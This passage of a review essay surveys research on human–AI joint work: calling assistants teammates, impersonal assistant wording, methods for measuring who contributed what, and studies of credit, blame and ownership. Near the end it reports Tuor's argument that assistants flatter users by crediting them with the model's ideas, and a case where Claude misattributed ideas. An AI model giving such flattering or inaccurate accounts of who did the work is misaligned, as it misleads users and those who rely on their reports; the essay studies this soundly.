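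When interviewees thought of the model as a tool, they treated an error as a limitation of the tool or as misuse, and a person remained responsible for the result. When they thought of it as a teammate, they were less sure whose error it was. One user-experience researcher said that once a model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some teams narrowed the model's task or added review steps until a person was visibly in charge. Others gave up on systems they believed would have worked.

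The same people liked having a teammate for brainstorming, when nobody has to defend the ideas yet. A software engineer compared it to brainstorming with another engineer, but said the final reasoning still has to be your own. In the survey example, treating the assistant as a teammate did no harm when it suggested comparing older and newer customers, but it would be a bad way to think about the join, which somebody had to check.

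Vishwarupe and colleagues show what practitioners worry about, but they did not test whether the word "teammate" makes users less clear about who is responsible.

A classroom study gives some idea of what people mean when they call an AI system a teammate. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, put an AI teammate called Alex Ivy into the group chats of 17 student teams for five weeks. In nine teams it challenged ideas when the group agreed too quickly. In the other eight it encouraged quiet members and pointed out overlooked contributions, but it was not supposed to propose solutions. The researchers analysed four of the sessions, using data from 48 students.

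Students rated the encouraging version as less helpful in every session, by about one and a half standard deviations. Some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet in their spoken reflections, these students used words like "teammate" more often than the students whose AI teammate challenged them, by about one standard deviation. A product team that hears users call its assistant a teammate should not assume that they find it useful.

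Students in both groups also used words like "we" and "our" more often in their reflections as the weeks went on. They may have meant only their human classmates. They agreed less and used less social language when replying to the AI teammate than when replying to each other.

Nixon and colleagues varied the role of an assistant, Alex Ivy, but not its pronouns, and they counted the students' words, not the assistant's. With only 17 teams, the true difference in teammate words could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. The researchers also warn that they cannot tell from word counts whether students thought of Alex Ivy as a member of the team.

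### Should an assistant avoid the first person?

Some critics would remove the pronouns altogether. Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, wants coding assistants to write like compilers and other programming tools, which report a result without presenting themselves as anybody. The paper proposes seven rules, which a user can put in an assistant's configuration file:

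| Rule | Instead of | Write |
|---|---|---|
| No first person | "Let me read the file." | "Reading the file." |
| No emotion | "Unfortunately, the test fails." | "The test fails." |
| No hedging that implies a doubter | "It seems like it might be." | "Unverified." |
| No preferences | "It would be better to use a hash map." | How fast each option is |
| No reference to earlier remarks | "As mentioned earlier, the config needs updating." | "The config requires tls_cert_path." |
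| No conversational framing | "So the issue is that the parser can't handle nesting." | "Parser fails at depth > 3." |
| No pleasantries | "Happy to help with your code review!" | "Reading the diff." |

Miller tested the rules on one model, Claude Sonnet 4, with 30 programming tasks. The model did each task 13 times with the rules and 13 times without them, for a total of 780 short conversations. A program counted the words and phrases that the rules forbid. The count fell from 1,233 without the rules to 33 with them. First-person wording fell from 735 cases, almost two per conversation, to one. Developers evidently do not need to retrain a model to get impersonal wording.

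The text also became 49% shorter. Some of the removed text was surely padding, but Miller did not measure whether it also included explanations and warnings, or whether the code was worse, and no users took part in the study.

The argument for the rules is that humanlike wording makes people check less. According to Miller, "I've fixed the bug" implies that somebody has verified the fix, while "Applied patch to line 42" prompts the user to look. The example is persuasive, but the pronoun matters little. The useful change is describing what the assistant did instead of claiming success. "Bug fixed" makes the same claim as "I've fixed the bug" without a pronoun, and "I applied a patch to line 42" is as easy to check as Miller's version.

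*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* offers critics further support. The review lists first-person self-reference among the humanlike cues that designers deliberately build into AI systems. It also notes that people may respond to a program as if it had a mind even when they know it is a program. If so, a notice such as "I am an AI" may not undo the effect of the wording around it.

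But the same review gives reasons to doubt that removing "I" would achieve much. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, the movement of simple shapes was enough for people to describe a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. An agent that opens files, runs tests and changes its approach when they fail will probably look purposeful whatever pronouns it uses. The third person isn't neutral either. According to the review, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker. Similarly, "the system found a clear gap" presents the system as a discoverer.

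Ibrahim and colleagues argue roughly that "I" does little harm and can make an assistant more pleasant to use. A better defence for shared work is that "I" shows the user who did something. Miller's instructions to the model include replacing "I verified that the test passes" with "The test passes." The shorter sentence leaves out whether the assistant ran the test or merely expects it to pass, which the user needs to know when deciding whether to run it again. Impersonal wording can preserve this information, as in "Ran 14 tests, all passed", but none of the seven rules requires it.

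Leaving out the subject works best when only one party could have acted. "Reading the file" can only refer to the assistant. When the user and the assistant are both editing a report, "Total not checked" might be an admission, a reproach or a reminder. The assistant can be clearer by writing "I haven't checked the total" or "Please check the total".

The rule against "as mentioned" also seems too strict. Miller objects that the phrase implies an observer who persists over time. But the model normally receives the earlier messages when it writes the next one, so the phrase can be accurate, and it tells the user where to look. This is presumably why Huang and colleagues accept "as we discussed". Impersonal instructions can also be inaccurate. Miller's begin by telling the model that nothing exists for it beyond the current conversation, which Miller admits is a simplification.

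Researchers still need to test whether impersonal wording makes people check more, and Miller proposes an experiment that would measure it. In the customer service studies, people who read "I" felt that the agent was doing more for them. Impersonal wording might therefore lead to more checking, because a user who feels well looked after may be less inclined to compare 1,250 people with 1,000.

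## How contributions to joint work are measured and recorded

If the employee or the manager wants to check the assistant's claim, "The comparison was my suggestion," they need a record of how the survey report came about. The report itself would read the same if the employee had thought of the comparison and the assistant had only written it up. Memory isn't reliable either. In a study by Zindulka and colleagues, people often forgot which ideas a chatbot had given them and were overconfident in their answers.

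### Why the finished work is not enough

The obvious way to measure a person's contribution to a text is to count their words. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of essays that students wrote with ChatGPT, includes two such counts. Suppose ChatGPT supplies 600 words, and the student deletes 200 of them and adds 100. One count is the student's share of the final essay, which is 100 of 500 words, or 20%. The other includes deletions as well as additions, so the student's share is 300 of the 900 words added or deleted, or 33%. Even these simple counts need a record of the edits, since the essay alone doesn't show who wrote what.

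Counting edits or words doesn't measure thinking. A student who carefully considers a paragraph and keeps it has made no edits. *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases*, by He and Do, reports interviews with 12 people who develop business AI products. One imagined making all the connections between ideas and leaving the wording to AI: "100% of the text is AI, but the thoughts are mine". A student can also type every word of an essay whose thesis came from a model.

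Some researchers instead measure how well the person's prompt predicts the final text. A detailed prompt leaves the model less to make up, so a more predictable text should mean a larger human contribution. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found an easy way to inflate this score. They asked a model to copy a few random ID codes from the prompt into the article. An article written from only a title and these codes scored as more human than one written from a prompt that supplied its main ideas, because the score gives the most weight to rare strings, whatever they mean. The same articles averaged 85% or 15% human, depending on which prompt was on record.

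Even a complete transcript doesn't show whether the user wrote a prompt or pasted in one that another model wrote. Suppose the prompt accounts for 60% of an article. The user contributed that 60% if they wrote the prompt and none of it if a model did, but the transcript is the same either way. Any method that uses only the transcript must give the same estimate in both cases, so it will be off by at least 30 percentage points in one of them. Amin and colleagues conclude that such methods can be wrong by half the contribution in question.

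One remedy is to record more. *Humanly* (2026) describes a writing platform that logs a person's typing and any help from its built-in AI. The writer can hand over a sealed certificate with a replay of the session. The platform can also flag unusual behaviour, which might catch someone who retypes text from a chatbot on their phone.

### How COTRACE works

COTRACE, a method that Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, starts from the conversation. It measures who decided what the work should be like, as well as who produced it. Language models do most of the labelling, in four steps:

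1. **Actions.** A model splits each message into small actions, such as asking for a chart. It labels each one as shaping (proposing goals, ideas or constraints), executing (producing what someone asked for) or other. It also lists the outcomes that the two parties are working towards, such as a one-day travel plan.
2. **Requirements.** For each outcome, a model lists the requirements, which are conditions that someone could check with a yes or no. "Include a rest stop after lunch" is one. The model notes which actions created, revised or deleted each requirement.
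3. **Influence.** The software finds earlier turns that are similar in meaning to the one where the requirement arose. A model then scores how much each action influenced the requirement. Direct influence, such as stating or fulfilling the requirement, scores 4 or 5. Indirect influence, such as providing context that leads to it, scores 1 to 3. Actions in the turn where the requirement originated score 5.
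4. **Shares.** The software adds up the scores for each party and each role.

The formula for the last step is:

$$M(p,\rho,r)=\sum_{a\in A_p}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{role}(a)=\rho]\;I(a\to r)$$

Here *p* is a party, *ρ* is a role (shaping or executing) and *r* is a requirement. *A<sub>p</sub>* is the set of actions by that party, and *I(a→r)* is the influence score of one action on the requirement. The term in square brackets is 1 if the action has role *ρ* and 0 if it doesn't. How much the user shaped a requirement is thus the sum of the scores of the user's shaping actions. The user's share is the sum of these totals over all requirements, divided by the total for both parties.

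COTRACE scores indirect influence as well as counting who said what first. For example, an assistant's draft itinerary earns points if it leads the user to ask for fewer museums. In a sample of 30 requirements that users created under an assistant's influence, 18 came after the assistant provided a draft, a plan or some other material.

### The survey example by hand

Suppose the employee asks what share of customers are satisfied. The assistant suggests comparing older and newer customers, the employee agrees, and the assistant does the analysis and writes the report. There are then two requirements, that the report give the overall share and that it compare the two groups. Reasonable scores would be:

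| Action | Role | Score for overall share | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for the analysis | Shaping | 5 | 2 |
| Assistant suggests the comparison | Shaping | 0 | 5 |
| User agrees to it | Shaping | 0 | 4 |
| Assistant does the analysis and writes it up | Executing | 5 | 5 |

The user has 11 points for shaping and the assistant has 5, so the assistant's share of the shaping is 5 out of 16, or 31%. Its share of the execution is 100%.

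These scores are open to dispute, and the result for this short conversation depends heavily on how one treats the user's "yes". One could argue that the comparison became a requirement only when the user agreed, since a suggestion isn't binding. The agreement would then score 5 and the suggestion 3, which lowers the assistant's share to 20%. Or one could keep the original scores but label the agreement as "other" because the user added nothing new, which raises the assistant's share to 42%.

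The faulty join barely features in any of this. The instructions for COTRACE exclude methods of implementation from the requirements, so the join counts as part of the execution, and the assistant's share would be the same if the join had been correct. The skipped check doesn't appear at all, because the user never mentioned it. One participant in a study of COTRACE complained that it also misses decisions that leave no trace: "it doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items".

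### Results from real conversations

Kim and colleagues applied COTRACE to 638 conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models accounted for 11–26% of the shaping, depending on the task, and 96–99% of the execution. They rarely set the overall goal, but their share grew as the goals became more specific. They often added technical constraints and correctness checks that users seldom specified.

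The researchers also compared these chats with conversations in which people worked with agents. The models' share of the requirements was much lower with agents:

| Task | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals, but COTRACE counts only stated requirements. An agent that silently chooses a method may have decided a great deal without creating a requirement. In simulations, the researchers made agents send a message before every tool use, and the agents' share of the requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. Some of this increase could come from agents announcing choices they would otherwise not have mentioned. The conversations also come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so the exact shares probably don't describe current agents.

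The assistants' share of the requirements also depended on how users wrote their requests, rising from 31% to 70% when simulated users gave only vague hints about what they wanted. This is roughly as expected, since the assistant has to fill in whatever the user leaves out. The larger share didn't improve the work, as the number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the output.

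### Can the labels be trusted?

To validate the labels, one of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations and accepted 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. These rates cover only the items the models listed, so they don't account for requirements the models missed. Six of the nine mistakes in the influence labels credited the wrong party. In some of these, the user had stated a broad goal and the assistant had worked out the concrete requirement, but the labelling model credited the user.

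Even many such mistakes would change the overall results very little. When the researchers deliberately corrupted 30% of the labels, the models' share of the shaping changed by only 0.7 percentage points. This is reassuring about the average across hundreds of conversations, but errors are much less likely to cancel out within a single one.

The results also depend on which model does the labelling. GPT-5.2, which did most of it, traced 37% of requirements to the assistant, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, traced 77%. Stronger models came closer to GPT-5.2. When given the same list of requirements, Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced scores for how much users shaped each conversation that had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-5.2's. A company that used such scores to judge its employees would still need to explain its choice of model.

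### Do people underestimate the AI's part?

Kim and colleagues had ten people work with a chatbot to plan a day out for their parents, then rate their own and the chatbot's contributions before and after seeing the COTRACE analysis. On a scale from 1 to 5, people lowered the rating of their own part in the execution by 1.8 points on average and raised the chatbot's by only 0.5. Their ratings of their own part in shaping the goals rose by 0.2 points.

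The large change was therefore in who had done the work, and people did not think afterwards that they had decided less. Nine of the ten said the analysis helped them notice something new. With so few participants and no comparison group, it's hard to say how much they learned and how much they just moved towards the numbers on the screen, which the researchers acknowledge is possible.

A larger body of evidence comes from interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues studied the 125 interviews with creative professionals. They noticed that some people described handing much of their work to AI and then insisted that they were fully in charge. To test whether people were underestimating the AI's part, the researchers compared different sections of the interviews.

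The researchers first sorted common phrases by who seemed to be acting. "I make decisions" counted as human agency and "I use AI" as AI agency. The share of AI agency was high when people explained how they used AI and much lower when they said who was driving the creative decisions. A second analysis, which compared the phrases by meaning, found a similar pattern.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone asked how AI fits into their process will naturally say "I use AI", while someone asked who makes the decisions will talk about decisions, and both answers can be accurate.

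The researchers then asked nine experienced creative professionals to rate the AI's contribution in 120 of the interviews, without showing them the section about who was in charge. On average, the professionals put the AI's share at 32 out of 100 for developing the ideas and 24 for authorship. They put its authorship at 40 or more in a quarter of the interviews.

The experts sometimes disagreed sharply with the person interviewed. One photographer and designer claimed to drive the creative decisions most of the time, but an expert gave the AI 90 for both ideas and authorship. In the example from that interview, a client wanted red tape and an embroidered heart added to a picture of a dress, and AI made the edits in 15 minutes. The client had decided what to add, so 90 seems too high for the ideas.

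The ratings also depend on who gave them, because each creative field had only one expert and none of the experts could see the finished works. The design expert gave the AI zero for authorship every time, since it can't legally be an author. Vintar and colleagues say that their results only "weakly support" the idea that people underestimate AI. The interviews contain no numerical self-ratings, so nobody can calculate how far off the professionals were, if at all.

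### Telling readers who did what

A short statement is more useful than a detailed trace to a reader who wants to know quickly how a text was made. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* presents the AI Attribution Toolkit, a questionnaire that produces such a statement. Its three main questions are how much work the person did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The user can then attach a short or long version of the statement to the work, much as photographers attach a Creative Commons licence.

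The toolkit is more informative than a plain "made with AI" label, but it relies on users to remember what happened and admit it. IBM Research also reports that developers at the company were reluctant to mark code they had written with an assistant, sometimes because they feared embarrassment. In the survey example, the employee could truthfully write that they had approved the report. If they also wrote that they had reviewed it, the manager might assume they had checked the total.

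Products could fill in some of this automatically, but many don't keep the necessary information. Three of He and Do's interviewees said their tools did not credit AI at all in the finished work. One data tool uses coloured dots to show which entries came from AI and whether a person has approved them. The dots disappear when the table is published, because the designers didn't want to overload readers.

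How a product displays the information can also change what people believe. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, tested four ways of explaining how a journalist and ChatGPT had made a news article:

| Design | What readers saw | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A short paragraph | Worst at showing the steps |
| Role timeline | A row of person and robot icons, with a caption for each step | Clear and easy to understand |
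| Task timeline | Five stages from idea to publication, with details on hovering | Good overview, and most often ranked first |
| Chatbot | A menu of questions and answers | Most informative, but hardest to understand |

The 32 participants saw each design with some articles that were mostly human work and others that were mostly AI work, and they could usually tell the two apart. However, the role timeline made the mostly human articles seem to involve more AI than the other designs did. The task timeline made the mostly AI articles seem to involve more human work than the text or the chatbot did.

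Part of the explanation may be that a timeline gives every step the same space. On the role timeline for a mostly AI article, the journalist has three of the five steps (having the idea, writing the headline and approving the result), even though ChatGPT did the research and wrote the whole text. One participant noticed that the split looked even until you read the captions. Nine people never discovered that they could hover over the task timeline for details.

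The survey report would look similar on a role timeline. The user asks for the analysis, the assistant suggests the comparison, the user agrees, the assistant does the analysis and the user sends the report. Every step is recorded accurately, but a manager who counted icons would think the user had done most of the work.

### What a trace can settle

Imteyaz and colleagues doubt that better records can solve the problem. They use "contribution dissolution" for the blurring of attribution, originality and accountability when agents take part in work while people are still forming their ideas. People who rely on disclosure statements and logs assume that the facts about who contributed what exist and only need to be reported. Imteyaz and colleagues think those facts may never have existed, though COTRACE would still produce a percentage.

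The organisers planned an exercise to make this point at a workshop in October 2026. Groups would receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of everything the agents did. They would then try to work out who came up with the central framing, whose position won a disagreement, which contributions survived the agents' rewriting, and who should be accountable if the main claim is wrong. The organisers expected that groups would find no definitive answers in the log. But the organisers also planned to construct the materials themselves, and groups could sometimes answer the first three questions from a good log, though they could not determine accountability from even the most detailed one.

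Ye explains why in a paper for the same workshop. A trace can show how AI influenced a piece of work, but the rules and expectations of the setting determine whether that influence was acceptable, whether it should reduce someone's credit and who must answer for any harm. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, for example, two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and reviewed the same student's conversations with a language model. One gave the assignment 0 out of 100 because the model had done the work, and the other left the score at 100. Neither changed their mind after seeing the COTRACE analysis.

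A trace can still show much about causal contribution. In the survey example, a log of the session could show that the assistant was the first to suggest the comparison, and that the assistant's join increased the number of rows from 1,000 to 1,250. The employee could use the log to answer the manager's question without relying on memory or the assistant's account. But it couldn't show whether the employee should have caught the error.

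Ye therefore proposes checkpoints, at which a person confirms that they understand a particular judgment, agree with it and will take responsibility for correcting it. Checkpoints don't require a record of every prompt. Detailed logs can be used for surveillance, and workers who expect a log to count against them have a reason to use private tools that keep no record for their employer. For the survey report, a single checkpoint on the number of customers might have been enough, provided the employee looked at the number before confirming it.

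## How people share credit between the user and the AI

Even with a complete log of the session, the manager in the survey example would still have to judge how much praise the employee deserves for the finding. The employee might get little credit for the comparison, because the assistant thought of it, but plenty of blame for the 250 extra people, because the employee skipped the check.

### The argument for a credit–blame asymmetry

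Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that a result like this could be fair. Their argument relies on three claims:

1. To deserve credit for a good result, a person must put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice.
2. To deserve blame for a bad result, a person need only have been careless. They need not have intended any harm.
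3. A language model lets people produce text with little effort or skill, but they can be as careless with it as before.

Using AI "elevates the bar for earning credit" while the standard for blame stays the same. Strictly speaking, the bar for credit is the same with or without AI, but people can now use AI to get a good report without reaching it.

The first claim is plausible as long as "talent" includes judgement, but much less so if the effort has to go into writing. An employee who picks the one useful suggestion out of six has shown some skill, even if choosing took ten seconds. *Authorship without writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares people who use language models with senior authors, the academics who direct a research project and may write little of the paper. If senior authors deserve credit, so might a user who directs an assistant in the same way. Three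 of the people who proposed the asymmetry also worked on this comparison, so they presumably don't think that using AI always rules out credit. But the comparison gives little reason to credit the employee in the survey example, who accepted the only suggestion offered.

The second claim is hard to dispute, but what counts as careless depends on the tool. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that people who vet generated text need to pay extra attention, because models cannot assess the quality of the information they use. The same standard for blame can therefore require more checking when a model did the work. An employee who had written the join would at least have had some idea of what could go wrong with it.

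The third claim was easier to accept in 2023, when most people typed a prompt and got text back. An agent can choose a harmful method that the user never considered, and people may then blame the agent more than the user, as participants did in the hacking story by Carro and Lagnado. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors often shifted blame back to people when they could no longer assign fault to the AI system.

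If the argument is right, AI will produce many good results for which nobody deserves much credit. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call these "achievement gaps". A writer who supervises a model might be held responsible for every mistake in its text but get no recognition when the text is excellent. That would give people a good reason to hide their use of AI.

### Testing the argument in four countries

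*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested how the public judges such cases. In a vignette experiment, 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore read and judged a short invented case about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it.

Each participant read one of six versions. Robin had written the post without AI, had given a few short prompts to a standard language model, or had used a personalised model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post was either useful to many people or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

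The table gives the differences between average ratings in points. An asterisk marks those that are unlikely to be due to chance:

| Country | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised compared with standard model | Blame: standard model compared with no AI | Blame: personalised compared with standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
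| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6* | no data | +3.7 |

Singapore has no figures for writing without AI because a programming error spoiled that part of the survey.

The results mostly support the asymmetry. Robin received less credit for using a standard model in all three countries with a comparison, and the effects were medium to large (0.59 to 0.96 standard deviations). Using the model did not clearly reduce blame in any of them, and in Britain it increased blame, which goes further than the argument predicts.

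Personalisation restored most of the lost credit in Britain and the United States. Robin got more credit with a personalised model than with a standard one, by 0.58 standard deviations in Britain and 0.68 in both the United States and Singapore. In the three countries with a no-AI comparison, Robin's credit with a personalised model was still four to seven points lower than without AI. Each difference could be due to chance, but credit was lower in all three countries, so a small penalty may remain.

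Chinese participants were the exception. Personalisation made no clear difference to the credit they gave, and they blamed Robin slightly more when Robin used the personalised model. The extra blame was no longer statistically significant once Earp and colleagues controlled for participants' experience with language models, their worries about AI replacing people and their interest in technology.

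Earp and colleagues suggest that a personalised model might repeat faults in the user's past work, which could explain some of the extra blame. This doesn't explain why British participants also blamed Robin more for using a standard model. Perhaps they thought that publishing a model's text after a quick skim was more careless than publishing one's own.

Participants gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one, however Robin had produced it. This isn't strong evidence for the asymmetry, because the same gap appeared without AI, so AI can't be the reason for it. Earp and colleagues also warn that credit and blame are different scales, so 60 points of one may not equal 60 points of the other.

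Robin also does very little in these stories, so the experiment doesn't show how much credit people would give someone who spent an afternoon rewriting a model's draft. Robin didn't put more work into the post when the model was personalised. Participants seem to have given credit for the earlier writing, as one explained: "It's Robin's own work that the LLM [is] based on". The researchers cannot tell whether the effort in that writing mattered more than its originality.

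The answers date from the summer of 2023, before most people had much experience with AI. Attitudes may not have changed much since. UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Leah Henrickson and Leo Leppänen repeated a 2017–18 survey in 2024–25 and found only minor changes in how people think about the authorship of computer-generated text. People's views on blame could have changed separately, though.

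### The same work from an AI and from a colleague

Robin used AI for either the whole post or none of it, but most joint work is somewhere in between. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 office workers about 18 kinds of contribution, from correcting the spelling to writing the full text. All of them had used generative AI and worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. Almost a third developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their job.

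The participants imagined writing something at work with a partner. For half of them the partner was an AI system, and for the other half it was a colleague. They said who should count as the author after each contribution. A score of −3 makes the participant the sole author, 0 makes the two equal authors, and +3 makes the partner the sole author. Here are some of the average scores:

| What the partner does | AI | Colleague |
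|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Adjusts tone and style | −1.83 | −1.45 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes as much as the participant | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turns the participant's notes into a coherent text | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Writes the full text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Writes the full text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

Partners earned more credit for contributing content, such as ideas, than for improving the form. They also earned more for writing more of the text. An AI that wrote the full text unasked got more credit than one that did so on request, but an AI that only made recommendations got about the same credit whether or not it was asked.

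Participants usually gave the AI less credit than a colleague for the same contribution. When the partner wrote half the text, for example, they treated the colleague as an equal author and the AI as a secondary one. But the differences for new ideas, for turning notes into a text and for writing the full text without being asked were small enough to be due to chance.

Participants gave several reasons for crediting the AI less. Some said that the work would not exist without a person who wanted it, or that a person decides what to publish. One pointed out that readers sometimes have questions for an author and said, "I'd like to contact a human". Participants also mentioned the effort people put into writing, but none mentioned effort by the AI. The first of Porsdam Mann and colleagues' claims may therefore apply to the AI's credit as well as the user's, since an AI that writes a report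 in two minutes doesn't seem to have worked for it.

In the survey example, the employee asked the assistant to do the analysis and write the whole report. The average score for an AI that writes a full text on request is 1.85, which is closest to making the AI the main author and only acknowledging the employee. Many employees would surely object, with some justification, because they chose the question and ran the survey. The participants also disagreed widely about this case, and some thought an AI could never be an author.

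### Less credit for the AI is not more for the user

On the scale that He and colleagues used, any answer that gives the partner less credit gives the participant more. This makes it look inevitable that if people give an AI less credit than they would give a colleague, the user gets the difference.

Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, had participants rate the author and the helper separately and got a different result. The 602 participants in this Macquarie University study considered an author who got a low, medium or high level of help with a short novel from either a person or an AI. The more help the author received, the more it affected participants' ratings of the author's authorship, creatorship and responsibility. Whether the helper was a person or an AI made no difference to those ratings, but participants gave a human helper higher ratings than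 an AI that gave the same help.

An author who gets a lot of help from an AI loses standing, but the AI gains less than a human helper would. Some of the credit the author loses therefore seems to go to nobody, as the idea of an achievement gap would suggest. In the survey example, calling the AI "only a tool" is unlikely to win back the employee's credit for the comparison.

The participants also thought it more important to disclose help from a person than help from an AI. This may be because an unnamed human helper loses recognition they deserve, whereas few people think an AI can be wronged in this way. He and colleagues describe earlier experiments with a similar result, in which people who wrote postcards with help were less likely to declare an AI's involvement than another person's, even though they did not think they had authored the AI's text. Yet in one of those experiments, 61.5%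 of participants thought naming the AI should be mandatory.

Readers' reactions give users another reason not to mention an AI's help. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 people judged writers before and after learning how much AI had contributed. Afterward, they generally found the writers less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, and the drop was largest for personal messages. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

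### What makes work feel like the user's own

Users' own sense of whose work it is can differ from the credit that other people give them. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), this sense of psychological ownership can develop through controlling the work, knowing it closely or putting something of oneself into it. The employee in the survey example controlled whether to send the report but knew little about how the assistant had produced the numbers.

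In the survey by Wei and colleagues, people disowned work they had merely approved, but felt that work was theirs when they had led it, gone back and forth with the model or rewritten what it produced. One person even felt more ownership "because AI failed so horribly", since seeing the wrong version had made it clear what the right one should be.

Understanding the work mattered too. One respondent who had used AI to write code they didn't really understand said, "I wouldn't consider this my work at all". They expected to be annoyed if they had to fix it, because they did not feel responsible for it. This is worrying for a case like the faulty join, where the person who has to answer for a mistake may feel that it has nothing to do with them.

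Feeling no ownership isn't always a loss, however. Many of the disowned tasks were routine emails and formatting that people would rather not have done. The survey also can't establish what causes what. People may feel that work is theirs because they led it, or they may take the lead on work they already care about.

Experiments give better evidence about causes, and they mostly show that doing more of the work increases people's sense of ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that getting people to write longer prompts can increase it. The paper also describes earlier studies in which people felt less ownership after receiving AI suggestions, especially whole paragraphs. They felt more ownership when they worked a suggestion into the text by hand than when the software inserted it.

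The evidence is mixed on whether personalising an AI makes writers feel more ownership of the text. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI help lowered writers' ownership ratings by 1.03 and 0.85 points, and personalisation raised them by 0.43, about half of the loss. But in an earlier experiment described in *Vibe Interventions*, people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, and personalisation alone made no difference. A user who trains a model on their old reports may therefore get more credit from others without feeling that the next report is any more theirs.

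Ownership can also affect what people do later. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of personal goals when a language model had written them. Those who felt more ownership at the start were more likely to have acted on their goals two weeks later. Ownership accounted for 32% of the effect of the model's involvement on action. Something else could explain both ownership and action, but the result suggests that a better-written goal is of little use to someone who doesn't feel it is theirs.

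### When a capable assistant speaks up unasked

If control matters, an assistant that takes the initiative could reduce users' sense of ownership even when its ideas are good. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) tested this with videos of a team meeting in which a voice assistant called TAI sat on the table in front of the team leader. TAI gave either good or poor advice, and either waited until someone addressed it or joined in on its own. For example, when the leader asked about holiday plans, the capable and proactive version suggested marking them in a shared calendar.

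All 50 participants watched all four videos. Half of them had leadership roles in real life and answered as if they were the team leader. The other half reported to a supervisor and judged the leader as a member of the team. The researchers measured three aspects of ownership on a scale from 1 to 7: wanting to control what one shares (territoriality), confidence in one's ability to do the job, and a sense of duty towards it. These were the averages from the leader's point of view:

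| TAI's behaviour | Territoriality | Confidence | Sense of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor advice, only when asked | 5.32 | 4.55 | 5.41 |
| Poor advice, unasked | 3.96 | 3.87 | 5.45 |
| Good advice, only when asked | 5.48 | 5.79 | 5.72 |
| Good advice, unasked | 2.19 | 4.21 | 4.53 |

Good advice from TAI did no harm when TAI gave it only when asked. When TAI offered equally good advice unasked, all three ratings fell by more than a point. Outside observers responded similarly, rating the leader's sense of duty at 5.37 when a capable TAI gave advice only when asked and at 4.16 when it offered advice unasked.

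This is some evidence that who takes the initiative matters more than how good the ideas are. But nobody in the study worked with TAI, and the three scales don't directly measure whether a decision felt like the leader's own. TAI also interrupted a leader in front of the team, which is probably more embarrassing than a suggestion in a private chat. In the survey example, the assistant proposed the comparison without being asked, and the employee may simply have been grateful.

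### What an assistant's wording could change

These experiments changed who did the work or what people knew about it. An assistant can also describe the same work differently. It might tell the employee "This is all your work", or it might say "The comparison was my suggestion" when nobody has asked.

Tuor (2026), in *Dead Cognitions*, argues that assistants flatter users by crediting them with thinking the model did, which the essay calls "attribution laundering". For example, a user types a muddled question and the model answers, "You're touching on a really important tension here", before explaining a distinction the user had not made. Tuor thinks training encourages this, because developers train models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people will nearly always choose the flattering one. This is plausible, but the essay offers no experiment to support it.

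Tuor wrote the essay with Anthropic's assistant Claude and told it to mark his ideas and its own in different colours. The prompts at the end show that he had to correct it. Claude had credited him with noticing a gap in earlier research that Claude had found, and had failed to credit him with the idea of using colours. One conversation is little evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

False credit could be hard for users to notice. In the memory study by Zindulka and colleagues, people overestimated by 12 percentage points how well they could tell their own ideas from the AI's. If an AI wrongly wrote "your idea to compare the groups", an employee who no longer remembered the conversation clearly might believe it and repeat it to the manager. If the manager then looked at the log, the employee would seem dishonest.

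There is less reason to think false credit would make the work feel like the employee's own. A compliment doesn't give the employee more control over the analysis or a better understanding of the join. It might make them proud of the report, or they might not believe it because they remember how little they did.

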